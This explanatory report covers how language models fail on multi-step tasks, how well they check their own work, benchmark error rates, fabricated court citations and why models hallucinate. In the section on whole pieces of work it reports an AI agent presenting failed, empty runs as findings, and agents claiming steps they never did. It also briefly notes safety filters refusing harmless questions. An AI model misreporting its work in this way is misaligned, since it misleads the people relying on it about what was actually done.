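# Limits of large language models on complex multi-step tasks and on checking their own work

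## How does a language model carry out a task, and what counts as a failure?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, a document or an instruction, it produces an answer in ordinary language or code. Such models now prove theorems and finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but they also get simple steps wrong, invent facts and miss their own mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, calls this profile "jagged". It reports gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but also simple errors that derail multi-step projects. Judging how fundamental these failures are requires some knowledge of how a model produces an answer and the different things that can go wrong in the process.

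A small task helps to keep these apart. A traveller wants the cheapest of three flights, will check one bag, and has a voucher for 10% off the fare of flight A. (The task is a cut-down version of one in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by Sinha, Arun and colleagues.)

| Flight | Fare | Fare after discount | Fee for one bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €200 | €180 | €45 | €225 |
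| B | €190 | €190 | €25 | €215 |
| C | €170 | €170 | €60 | €230 |

The right answer is flight B.

### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "flight A costs €200, and with 10% off that comes to", a competent model puts nearly all its probability on continuing with "€180".

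Most current models use a design called the transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation, attention, lets the computation at each position draw on the tokens before it and give more weight to the relevant ones. When the model is about to write the total for flight A, attention can bring in the €180 from the previous line and the €45 from the price list. The computation cannot use later tokens, so information flows only forward through the text.

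For a prompt p and a response of three tokens, the probability of the whole response is

P(r₁, r₂, r₃ | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × P(r₃ | p, r₁, r₂),

and longer responses just add factors. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), this is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over texts, including the one that an infallible travel agent would produce. So writing one token at a time does not in itself put any answer out of reach. The trouble starts when the probabilities that a model has learned are somewhat off.

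Each factor in the formula depends on everything already written, including mistakes. A model that writes token by token cannot go back and delete a word; it can only add a correction later. If it wrongly writes that the bag on flight A costs €25, the tokens that follow depend on that figure just as they would have depended on the correct one.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed how strong this pull was in the models of that year. They asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number, which it is. The model answered that it was not, and then backed this up with a factorisation, 13 × 745, which actually makes 9685. In a separate session, the same model correctly denied that 13 divides 9677. Over three sets of such questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications when it met them in isolation. Most of those falsehoods therefore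 came from the answer already on the page, and not from a gap in the model's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues had picked questions that invite a hasty yes or no, so the figure does not carry over to ordinary use. (Whether small errors also accumulate until long tasks become hopeless is a separate matter.)

### Training, reasoning and agents

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. Here the model predicts each token from real text, whereas in use it has to continue its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue for distinguishing these situations because a model can fail in each for different reasons.

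Post-training makes the resulting "base model" useful. Developers train it further on selected examples, such as good answers to questions, and alternate this training with tests until the model behaves as they want.

Reinforcement learning is one method of post-training. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can score an answer by checking the result.

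A model does better on many problems if it writes out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. In the flight example, the model would write the three totals before naming a flight. It then wouldn't have to do the whole calculation within a single token, and it could use each total when generating later tokens. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their prime-number questions, the error rate fell to 10% or less. However, a wrong total in the chain of thought can also affect later tokens.

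Reasoning models are language models trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an unusually open account of how the Chinese company DeepSeek made one. The company started with a base model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for following the required format, and training favoured attempts that scored above the average for that question. During training, the chains of thought grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became frequent. Accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

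Nobody had taught this model to check its work. It began to do so more often during training because checking led to more correct final answers. But the reward did not depend on the steps in between, so a faulty argument that happened to end in the right number received the same reward as a sound one.

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools, to carry out a task over many actions. To book a flight, for example, the model writes a search request, the software runs the search and pastes the prices into the text, the model writes its next action, and this repeats until the model makes a booking. The tool results and the model's own words accumulate in one text, so if the model misreads a price in its second action, the mistake can still affect its tenth.

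### Four ways to pick the wrong flight

If the agent recommends A or C, it may have relied on a false claim. For example, it may have written that flight C's fare includes a checked bag without ever looking up the bag fee. C then appears to cost €170, and the agent chooses it. The claim about the bag is a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a simple example in which the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for a person's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

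Some writers use the word "hallucination" much more broadly. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) apply it to any wrong response to a computation that is too demanding for the model, and even to a correct response that the model reached by accident. In the narrower sense, hallucination is only one kind of error, and many wrong answers contain no invented facts.

The agent may instead have picked C because of a bad plan, which compared the discounted fares without adding bag fees. Sinha and colleagues define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying those steps out. The agent executed this plan correctly, since every price it used and every subtraction it made was right.

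An agent can also have a good plan but make a mistake in carrying it out. Suppose it has all the prices and sets out to add the bag fee to each fare, but for flight A it takes the fee from the row for flight B. It gets €180 + €25 = €205, so A now looks cheaper than B. Mistakes like this can be the main cause of failure. *Aegis* (2025) examined why agents fail in simulated workplaces, and with the model GPT-4.1 it traced 75% of the failures in airline tasks to the misuse of information that the agent already had. The model could do operations that had failed in this way when the researchers presented them without the surrounding material. This suggests that the failures came from distraction by a crowded context, at least for this model, which dates from early 2025.

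The last failure happens when the agent reviews its work. It reads "€180 + €25 = €205", confirms the addition and reports that A is the cheapest. The addition is correct, but the €25 belongs to another flight, and the agent never went back to the price list. The traveller therefore gets a wrong answer and an assurance that it is right. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes a cruder version of this failure, in which agents claim to have completed stages of a task that they never performed. In the flight example, the agent would report a booking that had not gone through.

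Real failures are harder to classify. For *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), three researchers read the logs of 104 failed runs and had to discuss them before agreeing on a scheme, which groups 19 causes under planning, execution and the final response. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) uses six labels, including hallucination, and allows a single run to have several. The checklist in *AgentRx* (2026) is stricter about blaming a failure on an invented claim. It requires that the reviewer can point to the exact claim and that the agent acted on it.

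Some cases are still borderline. If the agent wrongly writes "bag fee for flight A: €25", the error could be a false fact or a slip. It seems most useful to check whether the correct fee was already in the text. If it was, the model mishandled information it already had, and a better source would not have helped.

### Detecting an error and repairing it

Verification means deciding whether an answer is correct. In self-verification, the model judges its own answer with no outside information. An external verifier is any checker other than the model that wrote the answer, such as a short program that recomputes the totals from the price list, a test suite for software, a proof checker, another model, or the traveller working by hand. The work needed to check a claim depends on the claim. Checking "flight A costs €205" requires one row of the table, but checking "flight A is the cheapest" requires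 all three.

Self-correction requires the model to revise its answer as well as judge it. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, divide the process into an initial response, feedback, and refinement. They found that researchers had used "self-correction" for very different setups. In some experiments the feedback came from the model alone, and in others it came from a code interpreter or a search engine. In some, the researchers used the answer key to tell the model when to stop, which no real user could do. Only the experiments without outside help test whether a model can correct its own mistakes.

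Detecting an error and repairing it are different abilities. Suppose the traveller finds flight A on the airline's own site for €225, bag included. The agent's €205 must be wrong, but the traveller can't tell from the difference alone whether the fare, the discount or the bag fee is at fault. To repair the answer, someone has to find the faulty step and correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) defines three tasks: say whether a solution contains an error, identify the first wrong step, and produce a solution with the right answer.

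A model can fail to find a mistake that it is able to correct. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) gave five models short pieces of reasoning on tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. GPT-4, the best of the five, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in about 53% of cases. But when told where the mistake was, models could often fix it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, find this unsurprising because, once the software has cut the text back to the last correct step, the model needs only the ability it used to write the first attempt.

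Models may lack that ability. In an experiment in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that was told only that its answer was wrong corrected it 16.9% of the time. When it also got hints about the suspect passages, it did so only 19.9% of the time.

A model can also correct an error without recognising it. Li found that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, recognised 10% of its errors on school mathematics problems but corrected 29% of them when told to recheck. It had presumably solved some problems again and reached the right answer. The study is small and its models are old, but it is enough to show that a model can be better at correcting its errors than at detecting them. Solving a problem again can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and a model that cannot distinguish the two has no basis for deciding when to keep its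 original answer.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who doubt that language models can be trusted with complex work may mean that models often make mistakes today, that they cannot catch their own mistakes, or that no amount of scaling (larger models, more data, more computing power) will fix either problem. The abstract of *Hallucination Stations* combines much of this in one sentence, claiming that beyond a certain complexity, language models can neither carry out tasks nor verify their accuracy. These three claims need different evidence, and any of them could be true without the others.

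Error rates vary with the model, the task and the date, and they do not show whether models notice their errors. An agent that picked the wrong flight one time in five but flagged each wrong choice as doubtful would be tiresome to use but fairly safe.

Conversely, an agent could be very reliable but unable to detect its own errors. It might choose wrongly in only one of a thousand bookings, yet be just as confident in that choice as in the other 999. This limitation also applies only to the model itself. A program that recomputed the totals would catch the €205 whether or not the model could.

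The claim about scaling concerns models that nobody has built yet, so counting the errors of current models cannot establish it. That would take a proof based on how these models work, or a trend and a reason to expect it to continue. A proof would hold only for the kind of task it addresses. Sikka and Sikka's theorem concerns tasks that require more computation than a model performs in responding. Comparing three flights takes only a few additions, so the theorem, even if it is sound, would not explain why an agent got the comparison wrong.

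## How often do current models make errors or invent facts?

The best models of late 2026 rarely get a question as simple as the flight comparison wrong when asked once. They fail noticeably more often when they are asked repeatedly and have to be right every time, and on whole pieces of professional work they usually produce something an employer would send back. Error rates therefore depend on what the testers asked and how they scored the answers.

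### Easy questions, asked many times

Researchers at Google designed a test to distinguish between answering a question correctly once and answering it correctly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 544 questions to 18 models without a search engine or other tools. One question involves counting the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Others involve reversing a string of letters, tracking an object through a series of moves, or following a formatting rule. Just over half the questions include an image.

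The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture but require the same skill. Every model answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of individual responses that were correct. The strictest score is the probability that 16 responses, four to each question in a family, are all correct.

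The strict score falls quickly. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the probability that four responses drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With five correct responses out of six, this is 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of these probabilities for its four questions, so a single bad response among 24 cuts it from 1 to 1/3.

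| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at one question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
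| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google, small) | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged only 86% on the strict measure. Small gaps also widen: Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29.4 points behind in the last. (A few points of that last gap come from Anthropic's safety filters, which blocked some harmless questions. The test counts a refusal as a failure.)

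The errors cluster on particular questions. If each response from Gemini 4 Carbon had an independent 95.6% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 0.956¹⁶ ≈ 49% of the time. The actual figure is 80.5%. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure comes from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

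A model that fails one question in a family of four usually answers the other three correctly on every attempt, so the failure seems to come from some detail of the wording or the picture rather than from a missing skill. The same detail often causes different models to fail. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three questions.

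Most of the errors involve images. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 label the causes of the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Gemini 4 Carbon, labelling the same failures, chose the same cause 84% of the time. On the strict measure, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families and between 64% and 89% on those with images.

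Longer reasoning improved scores on vision tasks only slightly. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Presumably a model can catch arithmetic errors by reasoning longer, but this helps little if it has misread the picture.

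Some failures look more like the execution errors in the flight example. The labelling found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure, 111 of them from the smallest, fastest models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step but then gave a different final answer.

None of these figures is an error rate for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a panel from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once. Of the 18 models in the results, 16 came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so the questions weren't written to catch those models in particular. However, answers from the tested models helped the researchers decide which questions to discard. When they cut each family down to four questions and found no flawed variant, they dropped one that models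 usually got right.

The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Four people attempted each original question once, without a calculator, and were right 90.8% of the time on the questions kept for the exam. Every model in the table except Flash-Lite had a higher one-try score, even though the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 right. People and models found different things hard. People did best on the visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

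### Facts from memory

Humanity's First Exam requires little knowledge, so it is of little use for measuring hallucination. Better figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version dates from October 2026 and omits questions that had become too easy.

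According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It would be natural to take this to mean that 4% of its answers are false, but the definition is

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it failed to answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. The denominator excludes correct answers, so a model that knows a great deal can have a high rate even though it is seldom wrong.

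Claude Fable 5.2 seems to be such a model. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy on the test, and also has the highest net score, 67. The net score rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and ignores abstentions. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate would then be 12/21, or about 57%.

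The table compares those proportions, applied to 1,000 questions, with those of a hypothetical model that knows little and often abstains. For simplicity, it counts partial answers as abstentions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 13% |
| Imaginary cautious model | 100 | 36 | 864 | 4% | 26% |

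The cautious model has a much lower hallucination rate, but the answers it does give are twice as likely to be wrong. The last column is more useful to someone who acts on every answer, and the column before it is more useful to someone who wants a model to admit ignorance.

Very small models can do well on the hallucination rate for this reason. LFM3-1.7B is third in the current ranking, with 8%. In an older ranking from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Judging by its name, it has about a billion weights, which can store comparatively few facts, so it presumably declined to answer nearly every question it could not answer correctly.

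The best accuracy and hallucination rates have both improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even leading models had net scores barely above zero, meaning they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. The best figures are now 79% and 4%, though they belong to different models. The rise in accuracy probably understates the progress, because the revision removed easy questions and lowered most models' scores.

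These questions are hard and test what a model can recall, so the results do not carry over to a chat about well-known subjects or to an agent that can look things up. They do show that the strongest models still state a fair number of falsehoods when they reach the edge of their knowledge. (Part of the explanation lies in how developers train and grade them.)

### Whole pieces of work

Most jobs involve more than giving short answers to exam questions, so Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, began testing models on tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Employees grade the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items on the grading list, and only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

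Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met that standard on any task in the November 2026 round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models repeatedly reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had difficulty picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for having them review their own work.

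An earlier round tested six models on 11 tasks, and the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

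Neither fault is a slip on a simple step. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, argues that this is now the general pattern. After trying Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Epoch's examples fit that view, since the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that call for judgement, but it goes too far as a general statement. Fable 5.2 still answered wrongly on nearly 6% of its tries in Humanity's First Exam, and its scores on AA-Omniscience imply that it gets about one in eight hard factual questions wrong.

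Epoch's test is small, and its graders are the people whose work the models would take over. The test also leaves out tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The finding that no task passed therefore partly reflects the removal of tasks that models can already do.

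Other tests of whole tasks tell a similar story with different numbers:

- AA-Briefcase, another test from Artificial Analysis, simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat threads and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, met more of the grading criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.
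- The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. As Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the best score as 2.5% in October 2025 and 16.1%, by Fable 5, in July 2026.

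These low figures are compatible with a low error rate on each part of the work. Suppose a report has to satisfy 20 criteria and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one. The model will meet 90% of the criteria on average, but if failures are independent, it will meet all 20 only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real failures cluster, as they do in Humanity's First Exam. The evaluation group METR publishes time horizons, which describe how long a task models can manage, but these usually refer to tasks that a model completes just half the time.

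The opposite misreading is also possible, because a report that meets 18 of 20 criteria counts as a failure here but may save its user hours. Someone still has to find the two faults, which is hardest when the agent has left something out and reported the job as done. GPT-6 Astra's blank runs come close to this, since more than a fifth of its experiment produced no data and the write-up presented the gaps as results. The survey of agent hallucinations mentioned earlier describes agents that report stages of a task they never carried out. These cases show that agents skip work, but they give no rate because they don't include a count of the jobs on which agents did everything they reported. Skipped work is also easy to miss, because a reader sees only the report and has to check the logs or files to discover that a step is missing.

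### Invented citations in court

Invented court cases are easier to detect because lawyers and judges can look up citations, and courts often say so in writing when a case does not exist. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers in New York filed a brief with at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked about them, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

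The main public record of court cases involving AI hallucinations is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions from that year. Charlotin's page showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 by 10 October.

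Of the 1,492 American entries, Vaquill counted 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and 2026 already had 361 by 12 October.

The database counts incidents, so it can't show whether models invent cases more often than they used to. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings prepared with AI, which nobody knows, though it has surely grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If six times as many filings involved AI and the share with invented citations fell by half, the number of incidents would still triple.

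The count also depends on what happens after the model makes a mistake. An invented case enters the database only if the user fails to check it, someone else notices, the court addresses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of that decision. The total would rise if judges became more suspicious or the rule for inclusion became looser, even if the models stayed the same. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), for example, includes suspected as well as confirmed cases in its count of 100 for the United Kingdom.

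The entries also do not show which models made the errors. Only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. ChatGPT is the most common, but products sold specifically to lawyers also appear, and a product's name does not show whether the user had a current or an old model.

Measuring a hallucination rate requires putting a fixed set of questions to a tool and checking every answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues did this for legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer, in a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They found hallucination rates between 17% and 33%. Those tools are now dated, so the figures are weak evidence about current products, but they show that the tools made things up even with access to real documents.

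## Why do models invent facts instead of saying that they do not know?

A model that cannot recall a birthday or a court case sometimes writes "I don't know", but often it makes something up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang (all but Vempala at OpenAI), offers a statistical explanation in two parts. The first is that pretraining leads a model to fill gaps in its knowledge with plausible guesses, even if every sentence in the training text is true. The second is that post-training could undo this, but developers compare models mainly on tests that reward guessing. A revised account, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on grading.

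### Producing true statements and recognising them

In the first part of their argument, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model that is bad at telling true statements from false ones will also be bad at producing true statements.

Suppose a finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts, V, and errors, E, which contain |V| and |E| texts respectively. Let p(x) be the probability of text x in the source of the training data, which contains no errors, and let p̂(x) be the probability that the base model generates x. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to the texts in E.

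The "Is-It-Valid" problem is a quiz about these texts, and a coin toss decides each question. On heads, the quizmaster draws a text from the source of the training data, and the right label is "valid". On tails, the quizmaster picks one of the errors, all equally likely, and the right label is "error". Nobody trains a base model to take this quiz, but its probabilities supply an answer: label x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of questions that this rule gets wrong, then

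err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the source.

Suppose each text states a birthday for one of 1,000 people. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so there are |V| = 1,000 correct statements and |E| = 364,000 wrong ones, and |V|/|E| ≈ 0.003. Everyone appears equally often in the source, but only 800 of the birthdays were in the training data, and the model learned those perfectly. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so each of those statements has a probability of 1/365,000.

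That is just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the rule labels every statement about those 200 people an error, including the 200 true ones. The true ones come up in a fifth of the heads questions and therefore in a tenth of all questions, so err_iiv = 0.1. The 800 statements above the threshold have a total probability of 0.8 in both the model and the source, so δ = 0. The bound is then

2 × 0.1 − 0.003 − 0 = 0.197.

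The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365 ≈ 0.199, just above the bound.

The proof treats the two kinds of wrong label separately. A false statement above the threshold appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

True statements below the threshold are not errors, but in the example they carry 20% of the source's probability, so a calibrated model must also put about 20% of its probability on texts below the threshold. At most |V| of those texts are true, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones can account for at most |V|/|E|, or 0.3%, of the model's probability. The rest of the 20% must go to false statements.

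This depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave the texts above the threshold too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down by a common factor would improve its predictions. A training run that has settled has no such easy improvement left. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and it was less so after reinforcement learning.

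The theorem applies to any system that learns to imitate the distribution of a text, not only to transformers or to models that write one token at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn the rules of spelling, but it cannot infer a stranger's birthday from their name. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already derived a bound for facts without a pattern. They used a method, devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953, for estimating how much a sample has missed.

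Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20%. The reasoning is that if the naturalist set aside one of the 100 at random, there would be a 20% chance that none of the other 99 belonged to its species.

The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of the birthday mentions in new text from the same source will be of birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the source will state birthdays for these people about as often as the source does, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

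The 20% is a share of mentions, which can be quite different from the share of people. If five out of ten mentions are of Einstein's birthday, three are of Marie Curie's, and two unknown people's birthdays are mentioned once each, the "singleton rate" is 2/10, even though half of the people appear only once.

The 2024 bound did not cover prompts or abstention, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds both. For N training examples, the newer bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

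err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. For birthdays m = 364. With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 0.2 and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 ≈ 0.19. With 10,000 examples the third term alone is about 0.9, and the bound is useless. For large N nobody can prove a much higher bound, because a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly about the others has an error rate close to sr.

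Simulations support the relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the relationship lets researchers use simple counts of the training data to estimate how often a well-calibrated model will hallucinate.

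However, the singleton argument does not explain invented references well, and these are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala note that the argument gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear repeatedly. That fits national capitals, which models rarely get wrong. But models have often invented references, even though a published article also tends to appear in many places, such as its author's CV, library indexes and the reference lists of other articles. Court decisions presumably appear repeatedly too, at least the ones that later decisions cite.

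Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models may explain these cases. A neural network does not store titles as reliably as a database does, and the first bound applies whatever causes a high misclassification rate. Their clearest example of a poor model involves counting letters. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models read the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and reached the right answer, 1. A longer chain of thought can fix this kind of counting error, but it cannot supply a birthday that was missing from the training text.

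Real training text also contains falsehoods, which a model may repeat. The theorem assumes training text without them, so it shows that clean data would not be enough to stop models from inventing facts.

### Why the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable

The bound applies to calibrated base models, but most people use models that developers have trained further. Suppose post-training teaches the model in the birthday example to write "I don't know" wherever it used to guess. It now makes no errors, but it still cannot recognise the 200 true statements, so err_iiv remains 0.1. It also writes "I don't know" 20% of the time, a response that never appears in the source, so δ rises from 0 to 0.2 and the bound drops below zero.

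Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would not be enough to stop models from inventing facts. A calibrated model would learn to abstain about as often as those examples appear. The rest of the time it would still give answers, including dates for birthdays that were not in its training data, with no basis for choosing the right date.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes an even simpler escape: a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though few people would want to use it. Looking things up also helps. Kalai and Vempala see a case for having models consult a database of facts, even one built only from the training text. (Proofs from computability theory concern a different limit. As *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) explains,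 a system can stay within it by abstaining, but may then have to restrict sharply which questions it answers.)

So pretraining explains where the habit of guessing comes from. It does not explain why the habit survives in finished products.

### How a model decides whether it knows a name

Finished models do decline some questions, and researchers at Anthropic have traced part of the mechanism. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they broke down the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affect one another. They found that features promoting a refusal to answer are active by default. When a question mentions a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress the refusal and the model answers. When the question mentions Michael Batkin,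 an invented name, nothing suppresses the refusal and the model says it doesn't know. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a sport for him.

This mechanism depends on whether the model recognizes the name, which it can do without knowing the fact in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. They suggest that the familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall an actual paper. The evidence comes from a few examples in one model from 2024, but the mechanism would explain how a model can admit ignorance about a stranger and still invent details about someone moderately famous.

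### Tests on which a guess costs nothing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores lower than an abstention, and on average it scores higher if it has any chance of being right. A blind guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

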